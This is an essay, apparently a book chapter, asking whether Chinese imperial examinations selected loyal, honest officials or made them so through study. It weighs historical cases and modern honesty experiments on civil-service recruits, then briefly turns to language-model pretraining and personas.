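Historians can't know what Zhu Xi would have valued if he had never read the *Analects* or had failed the examination, but they can compare groups of men. Some studied the books and never passed, others held office without passing, and courts occasionally changed the books or the rules of entry. These comparisons can separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the study if the groups did not differ in other relevant ways, but the groups nearly always did.

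### Men who studied and failed

Failed candidates had read the same books as the graduates, often for longer, and the examiners' selection had hardly changed the makeup of this group. If marks correlate at 0.1 with a value and 5% of candidates pass, those who fail average only 0.01 standard deviations below all candidates in that value. Failed candidates' values should therefore be close to what study alone produced in boys whose families paid for it.

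Elman estimates that about 1.4 million candidates failed at the lower levels every two years in the late Ming, and 2.6 million in the mid-Qing. They became teachers, doctors, notaries, merchants, printers, Buddhist priests, managers of lineage property, and "pettifoggers" who drafted lawsuits for a fee. Li Shizhen (1518–1593), who compiled the most famous Chinese encyclopedia of medicinal substances, failed the provincial examination three times. Emperors feared that such men would become rebels or outlaws instead.

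Two failed candidates led enormous rebellions. Huang Chao (d. 884) came from a family of salt traders, and an eleventh-century chronicle says he failed the jinshi examination several times before he turned to banditry. In 879 he asked the Tang court for a governorship. When it offered him a minor post, he sacked Guangzhou, and he later took the capital. Hong Xiuquan (1814–1864) failed the local tests four times, read a Protestant tract closely in 1843, and came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. The Taiping state he founded in 1851 fought the Qing for more than a decade, in a war that killed at least twenty million people.

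These two careers are very weak evidence about the average failed candidate. Suppose that loyalty to the dynasty follows a normal distribution and that only men more than four standard deviations below the average will lead a rebellion. Among 2.6 million men, there would be about 82 such men. If study raised everyone's loyalty by half a standard deviation, there would be about nine. A historian who found those nine scholars would have no way of knowing that study had kept 73 others from rebelling. Educated men were also better at leading revolts, since they could write proclamations and run an administration. Failed candidates could therefore be prominent among rebel leaders even if they were less likely than other men to rebel.

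Hong had also been a village schoolmaster, so he counts among the teachers until he took down the tablet of Confucius in his schoolroom and lost the job. He kept some of what he had learned. The Taiping issued their own *Three-Character Classic*, which used the same chanting verses to teach that God created the world in six days. They also kept the duty to honour one's parents and, as Inference notes, held examinations.

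Failed candidates and officials both went through the study, but comparing them is harder because failure itself can change a man's values. If failed candidates are less loyal than officials, the examiners may have picked the loyal men, failure may have embittered those they rejected, or office may have made the officials grateful. Continued loyalty among failed candidates would be easier to interpret, because men who remain committed after decades of rejection probably did not get their commitment from success. A man who still hopes to pass, however, has reason to appear committed.

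Pu Songling (1640–1715) shows that a candidate could resent the examinations and still hold the values they taught. He passed the local tests brilliantly at eighteen, then failed the provincial examination for decades while he taught in a wealthy household. In one of his stories, a blind monk judges essays by the smell of their ashes. When a bad writer passes and a good one fails, the monk says that he has lost only his eyes, but the examiners have lost their noses too. Pu hated the filter, but the story makes sense only if some essays are better than others and examiners ought to be able to tell which. In old age he campaigned against a county tax clerk who was overcharging farmers. The books he had studied taught that a gentleman should do this, and he had no obvious advantage to gain from it.

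During the Taiping war, many men with low degrees sided with the dynasty that had refused them higher ones. Luo Zenan, a Hunan schoolteacher who never got beyond licentiate, taught Way learning to local young men and then led them into battle. Several of his pupils became commanders, and he died in 1856 of a wound received outside Wuchang. Zeng Guofan, the jinshi who organized the Hunan army, appealed directly to such people in a proclamation of 1854. He accused the Taiping of destroying thousands of years of ritual and moral relations, and asked how anyone who could read could sit by and do nothing.

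Zeng must have thought the appeal would work, but he had other things to offer. Militia leaders could win official rank, and the court gave extra licentiate places to counties that contributed money to the war. Degree holders also tended to own land, which a Taiping victory would have put at risk. Luo's death suggests that he was not a cynic, but he is as unusual a case as Hong.

A better comparison would be between men who narrowly passed and men who narrowly failed. Haphazard marking weakened the examinations as a filter, but it would help here because it made results near the pass mark close to a lottery. The two groups would have studied the same texts and started with nearly the same values, so any later difference would come from passing and what followed from it. To measure the effect of study, a historian would still need boys from similar families who never studied, and few wealthy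 families had such sons.

### Officials who had not passed

More than two-fifths of Qing prefects reached the post by routes other than the examinations. They had the same duties and superiors as the graduates, so differences in conduct between the two groups might show the effect of passing the examinations or of studying for them.

Men who bought office are an imperfect comparison group because many of them had studied too. Wu Yue (2016), in *明清中國社會成員的制度選擇*, an article on how people chose among the state's institutions, argues that families combined examination and purchase, weighing the risks and using whichever parts of each served them. For example, a man could buy a studentship in the Imperial Academy, which let him skip the local tests and take the provincial examination. If he failed, he could buy a post.

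Wang Danwang, who was at the centre of the worst provincial corruption case of the eighteenth century, had passed the provincial examination and then bought a magistracy. As treasurer of Gansu province in the 1770s, he ran a scheme that sold Academy studentships in return for grain for famine relief. His officials collected silver instead, kept much of it, and reported droughts that had not happened to explain where the grain had gone. The court executed dozens of them after it discovered the fraud in 1781. Because Wang had both passed an examination and bought a post, the case could serve as evidence against either route into office.

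Men who gained office through inheritance or Manchu status had often studied the classics also. A son who inherited his father's eligibility had grown up in an official's house, usually with a tutor. Many Manchus of good family attended schools where they read the Four Books. Heshen, the dynasty's most notorious embezzler, had studied at a palace school and reportedly failed the provincial examination before he joined the imperial guard.

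Nobody appears to have measured what these groups believed. Peng records how prefects entered office, but does not compare the attitudes or conduct of graduates with those of anyone else. Records of nearly the whole civil service between 1850 and 1912 show that purchasers and bannermen (members of the hereditary military households to which the Manchus belonged) together outnumbered examination graduates. We can learn from such records who was promoted and how long he served, but not why he behaved as he did.

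Historians have traditionally judged officials who bought their posts harshly. *Sale of offices, corruption and formalization*, a comparison of China and France, cites the draft official history of the Qing, which called purchase a stopgap that could lead to corruption, and the historian Deng Zhicheng, who thought it was the worst part of imperial politics. The charge is plausible, but a man who has paid for a post wants his money back, even if he values honesty as much as any jinshi. The critics also tended to be educated men who thought scholars deserved the posts that purchasers were taking.

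Graduates faced similar accusations. *Three Impeachments* follows the censor Guo Xiu, who attacked a series of powerful officials in the 1680s. In one memorial, he accused three scholars of abusing their closeness to the emperor, whom they attended in his private study. Two of them, Wang Hongxu and Chen Yuanlong, had each placed second in the palace examination. The third, Gao Shiqi, had never passed the higher examinations and owed his start to his calligraphy.

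Later collections of anecdotes include a story about Guo himself, who was also a jinshi. As magistrate of Wujiang he had extorted money from the people, until a new governor, Tang Bin, rebuked him. Guo answered that his previous superiors had demanded payments and he had no other way to get the money. He asked for another chance, scrubbed out his offices and governed honestly from then on. The story may be embellished. If something like it happened, a new superior got Guo to govern honestly when twenty years of studying the classics had not, though he may have welcomed the chance to act as the classics required.

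The Qing often assigned magistrates to counties by drawing lots, so a historian could make a fairer test by comparing graduates and non-graduates who governed the same county in turn. This would hold the place and its temptations constant. Even then, graduates might have better records because of selection, because of study, or because they did not have to recover the price of buying an office. Comparing purchasers who had studied for years with those who had not would separate some of these explanations.

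### Who died for the Yuan

The collapse of the Mongol Yuan dynasty in the 1350s and 1360s severely tested officials' loyalty, which had become dangerous and which the failing government could do little to reward. Yang Weizhen (1296–1370), a poet who lived through the collapse and was himself a jinshi (a holder of the highest examination degree), wrote that the great ministers and generals had not died at their posts, and that most of those who did were examination men. The Qing historian Zhao Yi, also a jinshi, said much the same four centuries later.

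Hu Rong and Yang Fuxue's *On the Chastity-Pursuing Death of Semu Jinshi and Officials in the Yuan Dynasty* (2022) counts 43 jinshi known to have died for the dynasty, out of 1,139 who passed its sixteen examinations. Seventeen of the 43 were Semu, the Mongols' name for Uyghurs, Tanguts and other peoples from the north and west, who ranked below Mongols and above Chinese. Those seventeen make up 27% of the 62 Semu jinshi whose names the article treats as verifiable, but 17% of the roughly 100 it mentions elsewhere. Both rates are probably too high, because dying heroically was one of the surest ways to be recorded in the histories.

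No comparable rate exists for officials who had not passed, and many of them died too. Dilimishi, the governor of Zhangzhou, wrote "subject of the Great Yuan" on his tablet of office and cut his throat, saying that a man of his rank had no other way to repay the state. Bayan Zongdao, who had studied the classics intensively on his own without coming through the examinations, raised a force of about ten thousand against the rebels and died with more than thirty of his family. A friend at the Imperial Academy wrote that most people who studied Way learning were good at talking about it, but hardly one in a thousand acted as Bayan had.

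According to the official history, Baizhu, who became a jinshi in 1351, gave his family two reasons for his death before he threw himself into a well. The first was that a man who had grown up in the heartland and studied at the Academy could not be ignorant of his great duty. The second was that the dynasty had favoured his ancestors for generations and had paid him a salary.

Semu graduates had both kinds of reason, since the dynasty had taught them Zhu Xi and also given them privileges. They and the Mongols competed for half the places, though the Chinese outnumbered them by perhaps eighty to one, and they sat two sessions while Chinese candidates sat three. The examinations therefore selected them less strictly. According to Hsiao Ch'i-ch'ing (2010), in *Salient Aspects of the Civil Service Examinations in Yuan China*, the court designed the quotas to protect the conquerors' advantages,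 but unintentionally sped up their adoption of Chinese culture. The quotas gave young Mongol and Semu men a reason to read the Four Books. If they died for what they had read there, their studies had shaped their values more than the examiners' selection had.

Chinese graduates are a useful comparison because the Yuan had treated them worse than Mongols and Semu. Hsiao (2003), in *The Multiple Political Choices of the Literati in the Yuan-Ming Transition*, classified 144 jinshi from all groups. About 60% stayed loyal, by dying, fleeing to Mongolia or Korea, or refusing to serve the Ming. Another 31% joined a rebel regime or the Ming, and 8% had withdrawn from politics before the dynasty fell. The loyalists included many southern Chinese, the group the Yuan had favoured least, so privilege cannot fully explain loyalty. But almost no Mongols or Semu joined the rebels or the Ming. All the graduates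 had studied the same books, so something else must explain that difference.

Men without the jinshi degree were also loyal to the Yuan. Zhang Jia, in *明初的汉族元遗民*, describes Chinese loyalists who became monks or Daoist priests, refused the new court's summons, or would not use its calendar. The Ming passed harsh laws to force educated men to serve. These men suffered for their loyalty, so it was unlikely to be mere display, but they also had reason to avoid office under a founding emperor who executed officials by the thousand. Zhang Yi, in *元明易代之際儒士的政治選擇*, reviews other historians' explanations. Some stress the duty to one's ruler that Way learning taught, while others point out that scholars in the south had lived comfortably under Yuan economic policy.

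Most of the jinshi in Hsiao's sample made sacrifices for a fallen dynasty, which is hard to reconcile with the view that graduates generally conformed only for the reward. This is much weaker evidence about the effect of the examinations, because Hsiao's count doesn't include a comparison group of non-graduates who faced the same choice.

### Teachers who were ahead of the court

If the books instilled values, a change of syllabus should produce officials with different values. But a change can test this only if it was made for reasons unrelated to what candidates already believed, and the most important change in the history of the examinations was not.

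Hilde De Weerdt's *Competition over Content* (2007) uses textbooks, model essays and examiners' complaints to reconstruct how candidates prepared under the Southern Song (1127–1279). She finds that teachers competed to define a good answer. In the second half of the twelfth century, the most successful teachers came from Yongjia on the southeast coast and taught students to draw lessons from history about taxes, armies and institutions. Followers of Way learning at first criticized this kind of preparation but gradually produced teaching materials of their own. Their vocabulary spread through candidates' essays long before any court required it.

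The government's first response came in the mid-1190s, when a hostile faction banned Way learning as "false learning" and required candidates to declare that they were not adherents. Chai Zhongxing, a prefectural official, was ordered to make the same declaration before marking papers. According to the official history of the Song, he replied that he had studied Cheng Yi's commentary on the *Changes* since boyhood and did not know whether that was false learning, but that if it was, he would rather not be an examiner. The court relented a few years later and endorsed Zhu Xi's interpretations in the 1210s and 1220s. The Yuan endorsed them again in the early fourteenth century.

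Way learning therefore did not depend on the court for its first believers. They became teachers, then examiners, and eventually persuaded the government to require the views they already held. A Ming official who defended Zhu Xi's views might have learned them from the syllabus, but men much like him had put them there. The books and officials' beliefs would be correlated whichever one shaped the other.

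We can't assume that all of these early adopters were sincere. An examiner who admired Zhu Xi could reward a candidate for sounding like him years before the policy changed, so by about 1180 some students may have followed Way learning because it was fashionable. Inference also points out that the movement had to fit its ideas to the established essay forms to win a large following. The ban provides better evidence of belief, because for several years the doctrine carried a penalty. Chai is a convincing example of a sincere believer, but the candidates who signed the declaration and sat the exam left no record of what they thought.

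### A generation raised on Wang Anshi

Wang Anshi's curriculum comes closer to a proper experiment, because the court imposed it on scholars. In 1075 the court made his commentaries on three classics, the *Poetry*, the *Documents* and the *Rites of Zhou*, the standard for schools and examinations. He later added a dictionary that redefined many characters. The curriculum was dropped and restored along with his other policies, then remained dominant until the dynasty lost the north in 1127. Thousands of men therefore prepared for the examinations with books that earlier generations had not used.

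Early judgments of Wang's curriculum were unfavorable. Su Shi compared the result to barren land with nothing but yellow thatch and white reeds to the horizon. He had no objection to Wang's own writing, but he objected to Wang's wish that everyone should be like him. Wang himself is said to have complained that he had hoped to turn pedants into scholars and had turned scholars into pedants. Both remarks concern how candidates wrote, so they show that the curriculum made essays more alike, but not whether it made the men more alike.

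A quarrel at the Imperial University in 1126 is more revealing. The Jurchen armies had just besieged the capital, and the new emperor put Yang Shi in charge of the university. Yang was a pupil of the Cheng brothers, the founders of Way learning. He denounced Wang's teachings as heterodox and had Wang's image demoted in the Confucian temple. The official history reports that students had been using Wang's learning to win degrees for decades and "no longer knew that it was wrong". The students broke into uproar, other officials attacked Yang, and he lost the post.

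The historian who wrote that line disliked Wang's school, yet he describes something close to socialization, in which a generation had come to see a once controversial doctrine as ordinary good sense. The students also had a simpler reason to be angry, since they had spent years memorizing commentaries that Yang proposed to make useless. A student who believed none of it would have protested as loudly. Continuing to defend Wang after his books no longer helped in the examinations would be evidence of belief rather than self-interest. Many scholars seem to have moved on from Wang within a generation or so, which suggests that many were not deeply attached to his doctrine.

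Training under the curriculum did not make students loyal to its sponsors, either. Chen Dong reached the university through the school system that Cai Jing built, but in the winter of 1125–1126 he led fellow students in petitioning the emperor to execute Cai Jing and five other favourites. The following year he criticized the next emperor's ministers and was executed for it. He evidently believed that an educated man should speak out against bad government, which he could have learned from any edition of the *Documents*, including Wang's.

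An ideal study of this period would compare men who passed just before and just after 1075, and follow them into posts where they had some freedom to act. But men of different ages met the same crisis at different stages of their careers. The factional struggle would also distort the comparison, because whichever side held power promoted its friends and exiled the rest. Wang's opponents wrote the later histories that blamed the loss of the north on his learning.

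### The same books in Korea

Chosŏn Korea (1392–1910) tested candidates on much the same canon as China but restricted entry more. Candidates for its higher civil examination studied the Four Books and the Classics with Zhu Xi's commentaries, and the regular examination, held every three years, passed 33 men. Candidates had to submit a record of their ancestors, and the law code of 1485 barred the sons of concubines and of widows who had remarried. Most successful candidates came from the *yangban*, a largely hereditary elite. The historian Edward Wagner found that about forty of some 750 descent groups produced more than half of those who passed, though Han Young-woo has since argued that around a third of graduates came from humble families.

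Korean officials seem to have been more orthodox than Chinese officials, though they should have been less so if orthodoxy came from open competition among millions. Wang Yangming's philosophy, which spread widely in late Ming China, remained marginal in Korea, and scholars who departed from Zhu Xi's commentaries risked ruin. In 1659 and again in 1674, the court split into factions over how long a dowager queen should wear mourning. After the Ming fell, many Korean scholars kept dating private documents by the last Ming emperor's reign, and in 1704 the king built an altar to honour the emperor who had sent troops to save Korea from Japan a century earlier.

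This makes it unlikely that a filter as large as China's was necessary to produce a committed Confucian elite. But Korea differed from China in more than its rules of entry. Most families in its small elite knew one another, so they could watch each other closely and enforce conformity more easily. Correct ritual distinguished a yangban from a commoner, so families had a reason to insist on it whatever they believed. Birth was also a filter, and it admitted boys whose families had practised the rites for generations. Korea's orthodoxy could therefore have come from study, upbringing or fear of rivals.

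The sons of concubines are a more promising group, because they grew up in the same houses as their half-brothers and often read the same books. The state at first barred them from the higher examination, and after it relaxed that rule it still denied most of them good posts. Yi Tŏngmu (1741–1793), one of these sons, called himself a fool who did nothing but read. In 1775 he finished a minutely detailed manual of good conduct for scholars, wives and children. King Chŏngjo gave him a job in the royal library four years later, but Yi could hardly have counted on that when he wrote the manual. His devotion cannot have come from passing the examination. It might have come from the books, or from wanting to show that a concubine's son could be as correct as anyone. Yi is one man, though, and we can't infer an average from him any more than from Hong Xiuquan.

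China changed the filter when the Northern Song made papers anonymous and took away local officials' power to recommend candidates. In *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability*, Chen, Han and colleagues compare prefectures between 960 and 1127, some with prominent elite families, where favouritism was more likely, and some without. After the reforms, the prefectures with elite families saw a larger rise in successful commoners and less social unrest. Commoners who passed also came closer to elite graduates in scholarship and political achievement, which suggests that favouritism had been keeping able men out. Chen and colleagues do not measure values, and unrest could have fallen without any change in them, since a fair chance of rising could keep people loyal, as Huang argues.

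### Villagers no examiner ever saw

Most people in imperial China never sat an examination, so no examiner selected them. Evidence that Confucian teaching changed their behaviour would at least show that the teaching could work without selection. Kung and Ma (2014), in *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?*, looked for such evidence in peasant rebellions between about 1651 and 1910.

Crop failure drove hungry peasants to revolt, and Kung and Ma asked whether it did so less in counties with stronger Confucian norms. They measured the norms by the number of Confucian temples and of "chaste women", chiefly widows honoured for refusing to remarry. They estimated an interaction, the amount by which stronger norms change the effect of a bad harvest. For example, if a crop failure raised the yearly chance of rebellion by 10 percentage points in counties with few temples and by 6 points in counties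 with many, the interaction would be −4 points. This design has an advantage over counting rebellions, because a county that is always peaceful for some unrelated reason does not by itself produce the result. Kung and Ma report that crop failure had a significantly smaller effect where norms were stronger, even after they controlled for many other differences.

Peaceful counties might have found it easier to build temples, so the causation could run the other way. Kung and Ma therefore also used the number of Confucian sages each place had produced between 500 BCE and 550 CE. Qing rebellions could not have affected that number, but the sages might have left a lasting local tradition. This isolates the effect of norms only if the sages' birthplaces had no other lasting advantage. That is a strong assumption, since places that could educate a philosopher in antiquity may have had better land,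 older towns or richer families ever since.

It is also unclear whose values the measures capture. Temples needed donors, and families often sought official recognition for a virtuous widow because it brought them honour. A county with many temples and recognized widows may therefore have had wealthy, well-organized gentry, who could hand out grain in a famine or raise a militia. Peasants there might have rebelled less because they were fed or afraid, without thinking any differently about obedience. A record of grain relief in each county would help to settle this. If relief from the gentry's granaries was what reduced rebellion, the effect of norms should shrink once relief is taken into account.

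These counties could have had fewer rebellions during famines and still been violent in other ways. A peasant who had absorbed the duty to obey his ruler could still have fought the next village over water. In *Violence in Ming-Qing China*, Rowe (2014) judges that late imperial China was probably as violent as any society in history.

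## Modern officials measured before and after they join

Researchers can separate selection from socialization better in modern officials than in Ming officials, because nobody can test a Ming official's honesty as a schoolboy and again at his first post. Testing students before they apply for government jobs isolates self-selection, or who wants the work, because no government employer has yet had a chance to change them. Researchers can detect socialization by following the same people into work or by training a randomly chosen group of new recruits.

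### Forty-two rolls of a die

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, used a die task to measure honesty among 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, because dishonest students could lie if asked directly. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results. The researchers paid half a rupee per reported point, so students could earn more by cheating.

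An honest student would expect about 147 points, and only one honest student in a hundred would reach 173, but 34% of the students did. Nobody could prove that a particular student had cheated, since a few honest people are that lucky, and the students knew this. But students with higher totals were more likely to have cheated, so Hanna and Wang could compare the totals with the careers students said they wanted.

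Students whose totals were one standard deviation higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. Students who kept more of a sum they could have shared with a charity were also more likely to prefer one. Scores on short tests of memory and arithmetic had no clear relation to cheating, which suggests that an examination for ability would have made little difference to how honest the recruits were.

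The average student claimed only about ten rupees more than chance would have given, when a ticket at an expensive cinema cost 400, and someone who cheats for so little might still refuse a bribe. To check whether the game predicted real misconduct, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses in the same state. Hanna and another colleague had already tracked these nurses' attendance through surprise visits over two years. Nurses who reported more points than the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent while collecting their pay. A nurse's total did not predict whether the doctor at her clinic turned up, so badly run clinics probably don't explain the result. The sample was small, but few tests of honesty have been checked against real misconduct at all.

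Hanna and Wang asked the nurses whether they agreed with four statements, such as that a business in India can operate without bribing. None of the answers was significantly related to attendance. India's civil service commission has added an ethics section to its main examination. Four opinion questions are a much cruder test than that section, but its candidates have even more reason than the nurses had to give the answer that sounds right.

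Only 9% of the nurses reached 173 points, a far smaller share than among the students. This is weak evidence that government service makes people more honest, because nobody had tested these nurses before they joined. The nurses also played for sweets instead of cash, they played at their workplace, and 95% of them were women, compared with 60% of the students.

### The opposite result in Copenhagen

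Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2018) ran a similar experiment online with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each round, students thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. They won two kroner (about 33 US cents) each time it matched the roll. Over 40 rounds an honest student would expect 6.7 matches, but students reported 20.7 on average.

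The number of matches gives an estimate of how often a student cheated. If he cheats in a share *c* of the rounds and reports honestly in the rest, he will report a match in *c* + (1 − *c*)/6 of all rounds. The students reported matches in 52% of rounds, so *c* is about 42%. Students varied widely, with 14–17% practically never cheating and 17–23% cheating almost every time.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two choices, out of eight kinds of job, cheated in 36% of rounds, compared with 46% for the others. Barfort and colleagues later checked the careers of 155 students who had started work by the end of 2017, and found that the stated preferences predicted actual jobs well. The difference in honesty between those who entered public service and those who didn't was about as large as the difference by preference, although with so few people it could have been due to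 chance. Only 29% of the students invited had taken part, but the researchers found no sign that this explained the result.

The two experiments found modest effects in opposite directions. Danish students who favoured public administration were about 0.15 standard deviations more honest than the average student in the sample. Indian students who wanted government jobs were 0.06 to 0.13 standard deviations less honest than average, if they made up between a third and two-thirds of the sample. The weak examination filter described earlier, with a correlation of 0.1 and a 5% pass rate, would shift a value by 0.21 standard deviations.

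Pay probably explains part of the difference between the countries. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about 5,000 kroner a month more in the private sector, so those who care most about money have a reason to avoid government. Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between their favourite public and private jobs at nine pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, those who still chose the public one cheated in 31% of rounds, against 43% for the rest. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and reversed when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. Governments in many developing countries pay better than private employers, so they may attract people who would avoid government work in Denmark. The choices were hypothetical, however, and students might have chosen differently if the offers had been real.

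In Copenhagen, students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to want jobs in public administration, whereas in Bangalore more generous students preferred the private sector. Differences in giving and in how much students cared about wages accounted for about 30% of the Danish gap in honesty.

The students' expectations about corruption may matter too. A young Indian who expects officials to take bribes may see the job as an opportunity if he is willing to take them, and as unpleasant if he isn't. A young Dane has less reason to think this way. If so, a corrupt civil service would keep attracting dishonest people, and an honest one would keep attracting honest people. This is plausible, but neither experiment varied what students expected, and India and Denmark differ in pay, corruption and much else, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference is responsible.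 The students differed as well, since most of the Indians were studying commerce at mid-tier universities. Hanna and Wang also cite an experiment with 60 Indonesian students in which behaviour in a bribery game did not predict job preferences.

### After the first day at work

Most research on how work changes officials uses a questionnaire about *public service motivation*, the wish to serve the public through one's job. Many surveys have found that government employees score higher on it than other workers. This could be because motivated people choose government or because government motivates them, and most of the surveys can't separate the two explanations because they questioned only people who had been working for years. The evidence that this motivation draws people to government is weaker than one might expect. Pedersen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Attraction to Public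 Versus Private Sector Employment*, called the earlier findings mixed, and Ritz, Weissmueller and Meynhardt (2022) called the evidence for the general population "less conclusive".

In the Copenhagen experiment, students who scored one standard deviation higher on a public service motivation questionnaire cheated 8 percentage points less often when reporting private die rolls. The two measures therefore agree to some extent, though the questionnaire is easier to fake.

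Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013), in *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, questioned Danish physiotherapy students before and after they started their first job. Physiotherapists are a useful group because they treat similar patients in public hospitals and private clinics, so the employer differs more than the work does. The students' public service motivation did not predict whether they wanted or took a public job. It reportedly fell after they started work, but less among those with public employers.

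That pattern could easily mislead a researcher who measured motivation only after the students had started work. If all the students scored 70 before graduating, and two years later those in public jobs scored 66 and those in private jobs 62, a survey at that point would find public employees four points ahead. Both groups would have started equal and lost motivation, so the gap would not mean that the government had attracted more motivated people or made them more motivated. In the equation that divides a group's difference into selection and change, the public employees' selection term would be zero and their change term −4.

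Any such gap among physiotherapists is probably small. Andersen, Pallesen and Pedersen, in *Does ownership matter*, compared Danish physiotherapists who did the same tasks in the public and private sectors and found no difference in their general level of motivation. The kind of work may matter more than the employer. Among Danish social-work students, motivation predicted whether they preferred to provide services or to regulate them, but not whether their first job matched that preference.

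Departures can also make an organization seem to change its staff more than it does. If the least motivated tenth of a ministry resigns each year, average motivation will rise even if nobody's motivation changes. Kjeldsen's dissertation therefore treats attrition and socialization as separate effects. Researchers can tell the two apart only by questioning the same people more than once and finding out who left.

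The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, should be a good place to find socialization. It has a distinctive mission of promoting the interest of Europe as a whole, and its staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from any government. It also recruits its permanent staff through central examinations. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, used surveys of its most senior career officials from 1996 and 2002 to study where their support for this mission came from. Support was fairly high, but the officials' national backgrounds explained more of it than their time in the Commission did. The important factors were whether they had worked in a national ministry, which national party they were loyal to, and how their country distributed authority. Hooghe expected people from federal countries, for example,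 to be more comfortable with several levels of government.

The officials seem to have held these views before they joined, so this counts as selection, although someone measuring from childhood would call it socialization by their home countries.

Unlike the physiotherapy panel, Hooghe's study did not measure people's views before they joined, so she had to infer them from their backgrounds. She also acknowledges that some officials may have hidden their real opinions, although the interviews were anonymous and senior officials had little to fear from their colleagues. Contrary to her conclusion, later survey research found that international officials' values did change in service, and that the age at which they joined affected how much.

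### A lecture on why empathy pays

A randomized trial can avoid most of these difficulties because chance decides who receives the training. *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) tested empathy training on 213 new recruits to Pakistan's senior civil service, a full year's intake. All had passed a competitive examination. In a survey of an earlier intake, 70% said they joined for the perks and power.

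The researchers divided the recruits into four groups of 53 or 54. The first group watched a recorded lecture of about 18 minutes arguing that empathy would help their careers. It described what Google spends on empathy training and told stories of former officials remembered for their kindness. The second group heard that empathy is a skill anyone can develop, the third heard both messages, and the fourth had a lecture on macroeconomics. Everyone wrote a short essay on the lecture and discussed it online two weeks later.

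The recruits who heard only that empathy is useful became more generous in games with money, by at least 0.4 standard deviations. When a blood bank called the recruits two months later, about twice as many in this group as in the control group agreed to donate, but only when the caller asked for their exact blood type. In the following months they were also more likely to choose visiting an orphanage over attending a senior official's lecture, and they got better marks for teamwork. Neither of the other two empathy groups changed significantly.

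Oddly, the same message had no clear effect on recruits who also heard that empathy can grow. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that people do good partly to prove to themselves and others that they are good, and that a good act proves less if character is easy to change. Chance is a simpler explanation. With 53 people in each group and no adjustment for other differences, a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time. The message could therefore have worked equally well in both groups and appeared to fail in one. The successful result also needs repeating because the groups were so small, and no independent team appears to have repeated it.

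It is also unclear whether the lecture made recruits care more about other people. Recruits were told that "showing empathy is good for you", and a recruit who believed this had a reason to show it to his superiors. The academy organized the orphanage visits, marked the teamwork and supervised the session in which recruits played the games. In the paper's economic model, the lecture increases the outside reward for helpful acts, so the model does not settle the question. The blood donations are the best evidence that some recruits did come to care more, because the request came from a blood bank and had no obvious bearing on a career.

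The team also reported in a working paper that these officials were 50–100% more likely to choose social policies a year after the training. That would matter much more than a visit to an orphanage. But a note in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trial plans, shows that the team added spending decisions to its outcomes only in March 2023, after it had begun presenting results. Adding an outcome late makes it easier to mistake a chance finding for a predicted one.

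Another part of the trial resembles the Chinese examinations more closely. Three months after the lecture, the researchers randomly gave some recruits a popular book on empathy and others a book on econometrics. Each recruit wrote two 1,500-word essays, one summarizing the book and one applying it to his career, and the best essays won gift vouchers worth up to $150. Reading and writing about empathy had no significant effect on whether recruits visited the orphanage or volunteered to teach in a poor school.

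### Recruits in their twenties and boys of seven

One book and two essays are very little compared with fifteen years of the *Analects*, so the Pakistani result cannot show that the classics failed to change anyone. It does show that the essays could be misleading evidence, because a recruit could write 1,500 words on empathy, and possibly win a prize for them, without becoming any more likely to visit an orphanage. Similarly, the Indian nurses' opinions about bribery did not predict their attendance. Most of the surviving writing by Chinese candidates is of this sort, written for readers who could reward it.

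Age is the most important difference between these officials and the Chinese ones. Hooghe draws on psychologists who think new experiences influence people most when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. Physiotherapists and Commission officials began work as trained adults, whereas a Chinese boy might begin the classics at seven or eight. The small effects of a workplace on adults are therefore weak evidence about the effects of childhood study, but better evidence about the effects of holding office. A typical jinshi took up his first post in his thirties, when his superiors may have had little influence on his values, though they could still influence what he did.

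Some of what looks like the effect of early schooling could also be inherited. *Exploring the foundational origins of public service motivation* (2022) raises the possibility that this motivation is mostly a stable trait, with a large genetic component or roots in early childhood. Which of the two it is matters little to a modern ministry, because in either case it recruits adults whose motivation is already fixed. It would have mattered to a Chinese dynasty, because its syllabus reached children. If the motivation forms in early childhood, studying the classics could have shaped it in a way that no modern training course can.

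The Indian and Danish findings about who wants to be an official are harder to apply to China, because those students were choosing their own careers as adults. In China fathers usually made the first choice, and a candidate chose for himself only when he failed and had to decide whether to try again. India is probably the closer comparison for that decision, since office in China was the surest way to get rich and offered many opportunities to take money. If the men who kept trying differed from other candidates as much as the Indian students who wanted government jobs differed from their classmates, the loss of honesty would cancel roughly 30% to 60% of what the weak examination filter could add.

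An honest commerce graduate in Bangalore could take a private-sector job and expect a decent career, but a licentiate who gave up the examinations usually had to teach small boys or draft other people's lawsuits. Honest licentiates therefore had less reason than honest graduates to drop out and leave the competition to greedier candidates.

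## AI training as selection among existing behaviours

AI developers can keep exact copies of a language model from every stage of its training, whereas nobody can go back and examine an official as he was before he began studying. A language model is a program that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can compare copies from before and after a stage of training to partly test whether that stage selected something the model could already do or added something new.

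### From predicting text to answering requests

In *pretraining*, the first of two main stages of training, developers give a model a very large body of books, articles, code and forum posts, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a *base model*. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. To continue the worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some method of multiplying. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to fit what both of them want and know. Marks, Lindsey and Olah call the characters a model learns to produce in this way *personas*.

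A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Someone writes a transcript of a conversation between a user and an assistant, stops where the assistant's reply should begin, and lets the model continue. One team got helpful replies this way by putting fourteen sample conversations before the request, without changing any of the model's parameters.

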